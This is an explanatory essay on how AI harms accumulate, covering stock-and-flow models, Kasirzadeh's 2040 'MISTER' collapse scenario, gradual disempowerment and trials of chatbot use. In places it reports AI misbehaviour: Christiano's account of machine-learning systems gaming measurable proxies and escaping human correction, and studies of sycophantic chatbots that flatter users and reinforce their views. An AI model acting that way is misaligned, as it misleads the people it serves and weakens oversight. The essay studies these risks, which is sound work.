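# Planning for AI harms that build up slowly

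## What does it mean for AI harms to accumulate?

Accumulative risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that many smaller harms add up and interact over time until the total is severe. Writers usually contrast it with decisive risk, the risk of one abrupt event that is catastrophic by itself, such as a takeover by a machine far more capable than people. Accumulative risk is awkward to deal with in practice because each harm may look tolerable when it occurs, and there is no clear point at which the total becomes intolerable.

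### Hazard, exposure, harm and risk

Disaster researchers distinguish a danger from the conditions that let it do damage, and *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) applies that distinction to threats against humanity as a whole. A hazard is an external source of peril. A vulnerability is a weakness inside a political, economic, legal or other human system that makes the system more likely to fail. Exposure is where the hazard and the vulnerability meet. In the paper's example, an earthquake becomes a risk only if buildings or institutions can fail under shaking of that strength (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Harm is the damage that results.

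They write risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so risk can grow while the hazard stays constant. This matters a good deal for slow harms. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong medical advice at a fixed rate. The risk rises if more patients consult it, and it rises again if clinics let go of the staff who used to catch such errors.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four meanings of "risk" in the literature: an unwanted event, the cause of that event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. Its example of the last is a medical AI with a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice and an average liability claim of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. This calculation works well for one consultation, but multiplying the result by a million gives the right total for a million consultations only if every error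 costs the same. Accumulative risk is largely about cases where the cost of an error changes as errors build up.

### Accumulative and decisive risk

Kasirzadeh writes about existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Under her accumulative hypothesis, such risks from AI result from the build-up of "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time". The disruptions gradually weaken resilience (a system's ability to absorb a shock and recover its function) "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Her decisive hypothesis concerns abrupt, large-scale events that a superintelligent AI causes directly.

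Kasirzadeh quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the clearest statement of the decisive view. Ord treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes "any combination of events that is bad in sum". He holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed.

Taken alone, the passage makes Ord sound more opposed to the idea of slow catastrophes than he is. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects other passages from his book *The Precipice*. In one, on climate change, he allows that present actions could all but lock in a disaster that arrives much later. He would date that catastrophe to the point of no return, even if nobody had suffered yet. In another, he argues that if humanity's potential far exceeds its present state, merely locking in that state, for example by permanently giving up further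 technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, where nobody suffers at once but the long-term damage may already be settled. The definitions remain unsettled. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats an existential catastrophe as a type of possible event but finds no uniform account of which events qualify.

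So the two writers disagree less than it first appears. Both allow for a critical moment, but they differ over what explains the disaster. The decisive account explains it by the size of the event, while the accumulative account explains it mostly by the condition of the system beforehand, so the trigger might be fairly ordinary. A cyberattack that disrupts one country for a week could cause a collapse in another that has spent twenty years losing spare capacity and public trust.

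Accumulative risk also covers outcomes well short of extinction. Kasirzadeh allows her hypothesis to be read more weakly, as a claim about catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible. It lists mass unemployment, concentration of power and the erosion of shared knowledge among the accumulative risks. A planner can care about these risks without having a view on human extinction.

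### Four patterns of harm over time

People mean quite different things when they say that harms "accumulate". To separate these meanings, suppose that a process adds ten units of harm every year.

If each year's harm heals before the next year's arrives, the total never exceeds one year's harm. Similarly, an online service that crashes every month but recovers fully each time accumulates no damage, however many times it crashes. Incident counts therefore need careful interpretation. Grey and Segerie cite the AI Incident Database, which documents over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. We can't tell from this count alone how much of that harm remains.

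Without any recovery, the harm grows by 10 units a year, reaching 100 units after ten years and 300 after thirty. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

Harm compounds when existing harm speeds up further harm. If the total generates an extra 5% of itself each year, on top of the ten new units, it reaches about 126 after ten years and 664 after thirty. After one decade, the gap between the compounding total and the simple sum is small enough to miss in noisy data, but after three decades the compounding total is more than twice the simple sum. One of Kasirzadeh's examples is a government that increases surveillance, meets resistance from citizens, and responds with more surveillance.

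A threshold is a level of pressure beyond which a system changes its behaviour, often abruptly. Because it describes how the system responds, it can occur with any of the paths above. Harm that rises in a straight line can still cause a sudden break, just as steadily increasing pressure can suddenly shatter a glass. If the threshold is 80 units, the harm that only adds up crosses it in year 9. Compounding harm may also grow for years without ever reaching a threshold, in which case things get worse faster and faster without a sudden break.

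### A worked example with one stock

Most real harms partly heal. Kasirzadeh handles them with systems analysis, which Jay Forrester and Donella Meadows helped to develop. Its basic tool is the distinction between stocks and flows. A stock is the amount of harm or strain present now, and flows are the amounts added and removed each year.

Here is an illustration, again with invented numbers. An institution starts with no strain. Each year ten new units arrive, and 10% of the strain carried over from the previous year heals:

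strain this year = strain last year + 10 − 10% of strain last year

In year 1 the stock is 10. In year 2 one unit heals and ten arrive, making 19. As the stock grows, the amount that heals each year grows too, so the stock rises more slowly. It approaches 100, where the 10% that heals each year would equal the ten units that arrive. After *t* years it is 100 × (1 − 0.9^*t*).

Now suppose the institution stops working properly above 80 units. The table compares this case with an otherwise identical one in which 20% heals each year.

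| End of year | Strain if 10% heals | Strain if 20% heals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 33.6 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 44.6 |
| 15 | 79.4 | 48.2 |
| 16 | 81.5 | 48.6 |
| 30 | 95.8 | 49.9 |

With 10% healing, the stock passes the limit in year 16, while with 20% healing it levels off at 50 and never reaches the limit. The inflow is the same in both columns, so an assessor who counted only new harm could not tell the institution that fails from the one that carries on indefinitely.

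In general, the stock settles at the yearly inflow divided by the healing rate. Recovery therefore matters as much as inflow: either doubling the healing rate or halving the inflow lowers the final level from 100 to 50. A safe system can also become unsafe with no new source of harm. Suppose the stock has settled at 50 and the healing rate then drops from 20% to 10%, perhaps because the institution has cut the staff who did the repairs. The stock passes 80 nine years later.

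That last case is close to Kasirzadeh's idea that a system's capacity for self-correction diminishes as impacts pile up. The model is much simpler than her hypothesis. It has one stock and a fixed healing rate, but lost trust, lost jobs and overloaded power lines can't be measured in the same unit. She lists how to calculate the combined effect of small risks as an open question.

### Where the idea came from

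*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the step-by-step loss of human influence to AI, traces this idea to Nick Bostrom's 2002 classification of existential risks. Bostrom described a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes human potential or core values. He observed that this might take a long time, but that near-term choices could still decide whether humanity ends up on a path to it.

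Liu and colleagues made the case more general. They objected to the field's habit of counting something as an existential risk only if a discrete event leads to humanity's end within a fairly short time. The study of past civilisations led them to a different picture, of slow decline in which even a small outside shock could bring down an already weak system. The "boring apocalypses" in their title refers to this kind of collapse. They granted that some hazards are so large that vulnerability hardly matters, but argued that a policy aimed only at spectacular hazards might leave the overall chance of disaster almost unchanged.

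They applied this to AI, describing unemployment from automation, widespread automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda as individually "non-catastrophic". But together, such trends might provoke rushed regulation or damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with other dangers, including ones unrelated to AI. This claim concerns the healing rate in the worked example.

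A year later, in *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) proposed a mechanism for this idea that is specific to machine learning. The first half of his essay starts from the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. A police force, for instance, can check whether reported crime has fallen much more easily than whether crime has fallen. Machine learning widens this gap because it is good at searching through enormous numbers of strategies for one that moves a measurable number. Institutions that rely on it get better at improving a proxy, the measurable stand-in for what people care about, and eventually the proxy stops tracking the real goal. For example, reported crime can fall because someone has found effective ways to suppress complaints.

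For a while, people can fix this by noticing the problem and choosing better proxies. Christiano expects the repairs to get harder as the system becomes too complex for unaided human reasoning, until the repairs themselves depend on trial and error against some other measurable target. He doubts there would be a single point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for some time. Unlike Kasirzadeh's version, which ends with a trigger and a collapse, Christiano's may involve a loss of control without any collapse. His essay is an argument about where present incentives lead, and he offers no measurements.

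Versions of the idea have since reached policy institutions. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report by the United Nations' disaster-reduction office on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophe when they combine with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), published by the research organisation RAND, reports that Benjamin Boudreaux said at a RAND panel on AI risk that his worry was incremental harms that worsen over time. He too compared such harms to climate change.

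### Why slow harms need long planning horizons

Delay is the most obvious reason. In the worked example, the institution fails in year 16, but more than two-fifths of the strain present then arrived during the first ten years. Remedies also take time. Suppose the lead time from the first detectable sign of a problem to a working remedy is five years. For the remedy to be working by the start of year 16, someone has to spot the sign by the end of year 10, when the stock is at 65 and the institution is functioning normally. At year 5, a planner with a five-year horizon would see the stock rising from 41 to 65 and might reasonably conclude that nothing needed doing.

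Slow harms also tend to have many contributors, which makes it hard to attribute the result to any one of them. If the ten yearly units came from 100 companies in equal shares, the stock would still pass 80 in year 16 with any one company removed. Every company could truthfully claim that the failure would have happened in the same year without it. Grey and Segerie argue that responsibility for systemic AI risks spreads across so many actors that ordinary ways of holding someone accountable stop working. Legal liability and public blame usually need an identifiable act and an identifiable injury. A slow build-up may offer neither, so the pressure to act early has to come from somewhere else.

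Accumulated harms can also be hard to reverse. One reason is lock-in, where past choices make it very difficult to change course. Liu and colleagues point to security flaws in computer chips used all over the world, where a mistake in one component becomes part of the whole infrastructure. Christiano expects that countries that slowed AI down substantially would fall behind economically and militarily. Some systems also show hysteresis, which means that undoing a change requires lowering the pressure well below the level that caused it. In either case, a year of delay can do more damage than a year of extra harm, because it can also make the harm harder to reverse.

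### Accumulation without catastrophe

Accumulating harm need not end in disaster. A stock of strain that levels off at 50, under a limit of 80, leaves the people who live with it worse off, but it is stable. Kasirzadeh draws her accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. She supports the hypothesis with an imagined world of 2040 and calls for simulations to substantiate it. Her scenario shows that the hypothesis is coherent, but not how likely it is.

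She considers the objection that past societies collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a regional outbreak disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence for unrecoverable collapse, since most of the disrupted systems recovered. Interconnection can also spread help, and whether it does more good or harm probably varies by system.

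Benefits accumulate too. In a 2019 talk, Ord described knowledge, institutions and prosperity as things that people built up over some 10,000 generations, each adding to what it had inherited. AI may add to that stock while causing harm elsewhere, sometimes through the same system. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which could help stop someone from engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government identify people to repress. An assessment that counts only the harms will overstate the case against such a system. But the benefits don't simply cancel the harms, because protection from a pandemic doesn't restore the freedom that people lose to surveillance.

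## How do separate pressures make one another worse?

The institution in the earlier example had one source of strain and one rate of recovery. Real institutions face several pressures at once, and one pressure can make another worse. For instance, people who lose their jobs may stop trusting the government, and a government that few people trust may struggle to pass laws that would help the unemployed. Two accounts of AI risk rely heavily on links like these. Kasirzadeh's account ends in a sudden collapse, while *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, ends with people losing their influence over institutions that may still work perfectly well.

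### From a small fault to an abrupt change

Kasirzadeh takes four stages from systems analysis. First, a disturbance starts the process. It then spreads through a network because other parts of the system depend on the part that failed. In the third stage, a cascade, the effects grow as they spread. Finally, the system may cross a threshold and change abruptly.

Suppose a fault in a credit-scoring model lowers everyone's score in one town by a few points. Many lenders buy the scores, so residents can't avoid the fault by trying another bank. Some local businesses fail because they can't borrow. In the cascade that follows, the lenders report the missed payments, the developers retrain the model on those reports, and the town's scores fall again. The town slowly gets poorer over some years, until its largest employer runs short of local suppliers and leaves. Correcting the scores at that point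 won't bring the employer back.

Kasirzadeh describes two kinds of cascade in AI systems. In an error cascade, one system's faulty output becomes the input to others, which build on the mistake. In a feedback loop, the effect returns to where it started and the cycle repeats, as with the missed payments. She compares these to cascades outside AI, such as a small trading error that sets off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, or a power station failure that spreads through an electrical grid.

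Some loops add only a limited amount of harm. If each trip round the loop returns half as much harm as the trip before, one unit of harm leads to another half, then a quarter, and the total never exceeds two. But if each trip returns as much as the last, the total grows without limit. So we can't judge whether a system is in danger just from a diagram of which pressures affect which. We also need to know how strong the links are, and the four stages don't specify that.

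Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economic, political and military subsystems. In her decisive pathway, a single superintelligence can reach almost every part of society, whereas in her accumulative pathway, many AI systems each disturb a limited cluster of institutions. None of these disturbances is large enough to threaten everything, so the overall threat depends much more on the links between clusters.

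### A thought experiment about 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with "the perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. She made up its events and figures to show how a collapse could happen. In this world, AI assistants run much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. The letters of MISTER stand for the pressures in the table.

| Pressure | What happens by 2040 | How it connects to the rest |
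|---|---|---|
| **M**anipulation | Personalised propaganda and convincing fakes pollute public debate. Each success makes people easier to influence again. | It spreads the distrust that later hampers recovery, and it unsettles financial markets. |
| **I**nsecurity | Criminals link hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can't tell real documents from synthetic ones. | The growing cyberattacks lead up to the final trigger. Fakes that imitate trusted sources make manipulation easier. |
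| **S**urveillance and erosion of **T**rust | Democracies adopt mass monitoring of a kind once associated with authoritarian states. | People censor themselves, which weakens democratic debate and infringes their rights. |
| **E**conomic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Rival blocs have split the world economy. | Markets are fragile before the trigger arrives. |
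| **R**ights infringement | AI systems collect personal data constantly and enable discriminatory profiling. | Fear of scrutiny discourages dissent, and profiling deepens existing inequalities. |

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts halt essential services, and the already unstable financial markets crash. The losses lead to protests and riots. Years of disinformation have divided people, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems make more errors in the volatile conditions, and the errors spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and the collapse may become irreversible.

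Most of the links between pressures appear only in this closing sequence. Before the blackout, the pressures mostly grow without affecting one another, and the AI-designed pathogens have no role in the ending. This fits poorly with the accumulative hypothesis, in which the pressures should have been weakening society together for years beforehand.

The trigger is also enormous. Kasirzadeh writes elsewhere in the paper that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile system, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster in a healthy world too. To tell whether the accumulated pressures or the size of the attack explains the collapse, we could imagine the same attack on two worlds, one with the MISTER pressures and one without. If only the world with the pressures collapsed, they would explain the outcome, but if both collapsed, the size of the attack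 would. Kasirzadeh describes only the world with the pressures, so we can't tell from her scenario which explanation is right.

### Two objections and her replies

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past societies collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more interconnected. A good related argument is that survivors of past collapses could sometimes move to or trade with places the collapse hadn't reached, and a global collapse would leave fewer such places. That would make recovery slower and harder, but her hypothesis requires recovery to fail altogether.

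This gap matters because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the start of a disaster, its spread, the failure of efforts to stop it, and the failure of recovery each need their own evidence. They also set a fairly low bar for recovery, since people would only have to restore enough capacity for a viable future, not recreate today's institutions or technologies. Kasirzadeh's COVID-19 example bears only on the spread. She also points to the MISTER scenario, but it is invented, so it can't be evidence that a real collapse would be permanent. Her reply is much more convincing as a defence of the weaker claim that accumulating harms could cause a global catastrophe.

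Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage, because it captures how AI really interacts with society and shows the need to monitor thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. But even a realistic model is of little use if nobody can estimate its parts, and she acknowledges in a footnote that developing and validating suitable dynamic models remains a major challenge.

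She also compares the monitoring she has in mind to how financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system. That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, financial markets work within relatively well-defined limits of capital and regulation, while AI systems are more opaque and contain more feedback.

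Still, the objection asks for too much, because nobody has to predict the whole of society to find one dangerous link and weaken it. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, although other routes may stay open. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a simple pathway in which capable AI comes into widespread use, displaces people from paid work and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Researchers could collect data on every step, and a government could intervene at the last one by making sure that people's needs are met whether or not they have jobs. But a chain that runs in one direction makes the problem manageable partly by leaving out the feedback between pressures, which is what made the problem difficult.

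### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a blackout or a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They start by asking why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. One reason is that people have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. *Position*, a version of the argument for a machine learning conference, also emphasises an implicit reason: institutions have needed human participation to function.

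This need gives people leverage even when they aren't trying to use it. A company that needs workers has to offer wages and conditions that they will accept. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of them may refuse to cooperate. Culture has also depended on people, since a song or a political idea could spread only if people found it worth repeating. This leverage doesn't guarantee good treatment, as the history of forced labour shows, but it limits how far an institution can depart from what people will tolerate.

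AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human participation, and competition makes the substitute hard to refuse. Suppose one of ten freight companies keeps its human dispatchers while the other nine switch to AI dispatchers that cost a tenth as much. The nine can lower their prices, so the tenth has to switch too or lose its customers. Governments may face similar pressure from rival states. People can lose influence this way even if nobody wants them to, because wanting to avoid falling behind is enough reason to switch.

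As institutions stop needing people, people lose the leverage that came with being needed, even if they keep all their formal rights. A strike by dispatchers doesn't threaten a company that employs none, and a government with automated police no longer has to worry that officers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

At present, people can often use one system to correct another. If employers treat them badly, they can vote for better labour laws. If a government abuses its power, journalists can expose it and workers can strike. If the media mislead them, they can spend their money elsewhere or ask the government to step in. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken people's position in the economy, culture and the state at the same time, so people could no longer use one to correct another.

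A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies depends less on its citizens' wages, so it has less reason to listen when they ask it to protect those wages. If wages fall, citizens have less money for independent journalism and political campaigns. AI-generated content also increasingly shapes what they believe, which can make it harder for them to organise. Their loss of influence is hard to reverse because they would need influence to reverse it.

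Solving AI alignment in the usual technical sense wouldn't necessarily help. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals. A freight company's AI can do exactly what the company wants and still put the dispatchers out of work. Duvenaud put the probability of "doom", meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80% by 2100. That figure is his personal judgement and can't be derived from the argument alone.

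Measured effects on workers help test the claim that competition removes people, but the claim that people's rights depend on their usefulness is harder to test. Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they vote in large numbers and receive generous pensions. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, so we can't infer from their case what would happen if almost nobody worked. States that live off oil revenue may be a closer comparison. Several are autocracies, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions built while people had leverage can outlast some loss of that leverage.

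The claim of irreversibility needs the most additional support. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect all three to weaken, but they don't show that all three would disappear.

### Four ways for events to combine

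Climate scientists have a useful way of separating the different meanings of "interaction". In *A Typology of Compound Weather and Climate Events* (2020), Jakob Zscheischler and colleagues sort compound events into four types.

In a preconditioned event, an existing condition makes a hazard's impact worse, as when heavy rain falls on saturated soil. An AI equivalent would be a hospital that lets go of the staff who can read scans unaided, then loses its diagnostic software for a week. With those staff still there, the same failure would have been only a nuisance.

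In a multivariate event, several drivers or hazards together cause the impact. A storm surge and a swollen river may flood a town that could have coped with either one alone. Similarly, a fake recording of a candidate might spread the week of an election while a faulty moderation system deletes the official correction.

Temporally compounding events follow one another. A second storm, for example, does more damage if it arrives before anyone has repaired the roofs. The time between AI-automated cyberattacks may likewise matter as much as their number. If they hit a city's benefits office three times in two months, the backlog of unpaid claims might be larger at the start of each attack.

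Spatially compounding events strike several connected places and cause a combined impact, as when harvests fail in several exporting countries in the same year. A shared AI model can connect places that are far apart. Hacker and colleagues warn that biased outputs from one widely used language model could affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. If employers in twenty cities screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects in one city can't solve the problem by applying in another.

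A disaster can belong to more than one type. In the MISTER scenario, distrust is a precondition that worsens the blackout, and the attack on three continents is spatially compounding. All four types describe how hazards or conditions combine to produce an impact, but they don't explain how two pressures can keep worsening each other for decades. We need to return to stocks and flows for that.

### A worked example with two pressures

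Here is another illustration with invented numbers. Call the two pressures job insecurity and distrust of government. Both start at zero. Each gains 5 units a year from outside causes, and 10% of each heals. Each may also gain a percentage of the other's stock, which we can call the coupling:

insecurity this year = insecurity last year + 5 − 10% of insecurity last year + coupling × distrust last year

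The equation for distrust is the same with the two names swapped. Because the pressures are identical, one column in the table covers both for each coupling strength.

| End of year | No coupling | 5% coupling | 10% coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 20.5 | 22.6 | 25.0 |
| 10 | 32.6 | 40.1 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 43.9 | 64.2 | 100.0 |
| 30 | 47.9 | 78.5 | 150.0 |
| 50 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 250.0 |
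| Eventually | 50 | 100 | no ceiling |

Without coupling, each pressure settles at 50, where the 10% that heals each year equals the 5 units that arrive. With 5% coupling, that stock of 50 adds 2.5 units a year to the other pressure, which is enough to sustain another 25 units there. Those 25 add 1.25 units a year in return, which sustain another 12.5. Each trip around the loop adds half as much as the one before, so the sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … approaches 100.

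With 10% coupling, a stock of 50 adds 5 units a year to the other pressure, enough to sustain another 50 there. Coupling adds exactly as much as healing removes, so both pressures rise by 5 units a year for as long as the outside causes continue. With coupling above 10%, they would rise faster and faster.

An assessor who treated the pressures as independent would forecast 50 in every column. Data from the early years would do little to correct that forecast. After five years, the uncoupled pressure is at 20.5 and the one with 5% coupling is at 22.6, a difference that measurement error could easily hide.

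The couplings needn't be equal. This system has a ceiling if the product of the couplings is smaller than the product of the healing rates. So if job insecurity adds to distrust but distrust adds nothing to job insecurity, there is always a ceiling. Weakening one link can be enough to stop a runaway. Suppose both couplings are 10% and a government halves the effect of job insecurity on distrust, perhaps with better unemployment support. Distrust then settles at 150 and job insecurity at 200, which are both high. Cutting the link completely would bring distrust down to 50 and job insecurity to 100.

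### What data would an estimate need?

To estimate a real coupling, researchers would first need repeated measurements of both stocks, in many places and over many years. Counts of new layoffs or scandals measure only the inflows. Even a long, accurate record of one pressure wouldn't be enough. In the example, job insecurity with 10% healing and 5% coupling follows exactly the same path as uncoupled job insecurity with 5% healing, so an assessor with only that record might conclude that job insecurity heals slowly and overlook distrust.

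Researchers can tell the two explanations apart when one pressure changes for reasons unrelated to the other. Suppose companies automate their warehouses in some towns several years earlier than in similar towns. Surveys of trust before and after each change could show whether distrust grew more after job losses in those towns than it did in the towns still waiting. To test whether distrust affects jobs in turn, researchers would need cases where trust fell for reasons unrelated to employment, such as a local corruption scandal. Without such cases, a national recession that raised both pressures at once would look just like a coupling. Researchers would also need to estimate healing, for example from towns where the layoffs stopped.

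We don't need to measure job insecurity and distrust in the same unit. One coupling might be the points of trust lost per thousand lost jobs, and the other the jobs lost per point of trust lost. The units cancel when we multiply the two, so we can still compare the result with the healing rates. This avoids part of the problem of adding up unlike harms, but we learn only whether there is a ceiling, not how bad life would be beneath it.

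Imprecision is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a very good study puts both couplings at 5%, give or take 3 percentage points. Each pressure in the example could then settle anywhere from about 63, if the couplings are 2%, to 250, if they are 8%. Couplings can also be negative, for instance if job losses lead people to demand reforms that restore trust. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this kind of social resistance. With a coupling of −5% in both directions, each pressure would settle at about 33, lower than if the two didn't interact.

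Climate researchers are further along with this kind of work, but they have also found it difficult. *Guidelines for Studying Diverse Types of Compound Weather and Climate Events* describes a need to combine knowledge of the underlying processes with statistical methods and climate model output. Those models are based on well-tested physics and can simulate combinations of events that rarely appear in the historical record. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how job losses, distrust and AI affect one another, so estimates of these effects will have to come mostly from observed cases.

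## Is there evidence that harm builds up through repeated use of AI?

A common way to test an AI system for safety is to check a sample of its answers individually for dangerous instructions, abuse or falsehoods. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that a system could pass such a test and still be unsafe to use every day for years. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because safety work concentrates on single outputs, identifiable incidents and vivid catastrophes.

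Their example is someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the person's distress and offers a plausible interpretation, so a reviewer would approve every one. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and keep supplying them, until the person finds it harder to consider any others. The person's questions also change, because they depend partly on the assistant's earlier answers. A reviewer who works through a fixed list of questions would miss both changes.

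This seems right as a point about evidence, but it doesn't show that repeated use does any harm, and Li and colleagues say their example is only an illustration. One bad answer also doesn't show that sustained use is harmful, because the person may notice the mistake, talk to a friend and forget about it. Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether harm builds up, and they have only recently started to do so.

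### Trials that last a few weeks

We can learn little about cause and effect by comparing heavy users of AI with everyone else. A heavy user who is isolated may be so because of the assistant, or may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups are similar at the start.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The first version of their report, in March 2025, described several small differences between the groups.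 For example, people who used a voice were slightly less lonely. According to Li and colleagues, the updated report found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the outcomes.

Every group in this trial used ChatGPT, so the null result covers only the effects of different voices and topics. The trial didn't test whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot did end the month lonelier and more dependent on it than others who had started at the same level. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign the extra minutes, and a person having a bad month might both chat more and feel lonelier. The trial therefore found an association after four weeks, but no evidence that the assigned conditions caused harm that grew or lasted.

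Trials with a comparison group that doesn't use AI are rarer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes one in which people spent three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that this trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a short-lived benefit in a seven-day study, where people felt less lonely after each daily session than before it. Loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the chatbot probably had little to do with the longer decline.

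Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found clearer effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by varying how the chatbot behaved. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a neutral chatbot, one that challenged their views, a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever they thought, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

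People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They were also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family, a gap 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), which researchers generally call small. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

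The timing of these effects matters more than their size for judging whether harm builds up. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early in the trial and persisted through all three weeks. Of the feelings that participants rated after each conversation, only feeling understood by the chatbot increased over time, and it increased fastest with the sycophantic one. The trial can't show whether any effect lasted after the conversations stopped, because the final survey came at the end of the three weeks.

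The effects could be larger or smaller in everyday life. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where the user's plan was questionable, because flattery is most likely to matter there. But their chatbots kept no information between conversations, while many commercial assistants store what users have told them.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern people associate with addiction, in which someone wants a thing more while enjoying it less. They altered the internal activity of a language model to make five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

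At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. The sadness people felt when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions and faster with the warmer ones. 23% of participants came to want the conversations more while liking them less. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern.

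This is the best experimental evidence so far that something builds up with use, but it is weaker than it looks. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, and people often feel sad when something ends. The warm versions also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health by the end of the month. Participants felt less understood by their chatbots as the weeks passed, whereas those in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial felt more understood. The two trials used different models, topics and countries, so we don't know what explains the difference.

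Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to the model once and answered a survey a month later. One conversation with a warm version had no detectable effect on people's interest in future AI companionship, whereas a month of conversations raised it by about 6 points. This could be an example of trajectory neglect, since a test of single conversations would have missed the effect, but the timing of the surveys could also explain the difference. People in the month-long trial answered while the conversations were still fresh, whereas the others had gone a month without any. A single conversation may also have an effect that fades within a month.

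### What remains after people stop

Researchers can test how much of an effect goes away by taking AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and used a browser extension to block more than thirty AI assistants. They randomly assigned participants to go without AI for either two weeks or one day.

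Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and people in that group reported meeting more people in person. Some said they asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, when they would normally have asked an assistant. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so people may lose some human contact through AI even if they never treat it as a companion. The study found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

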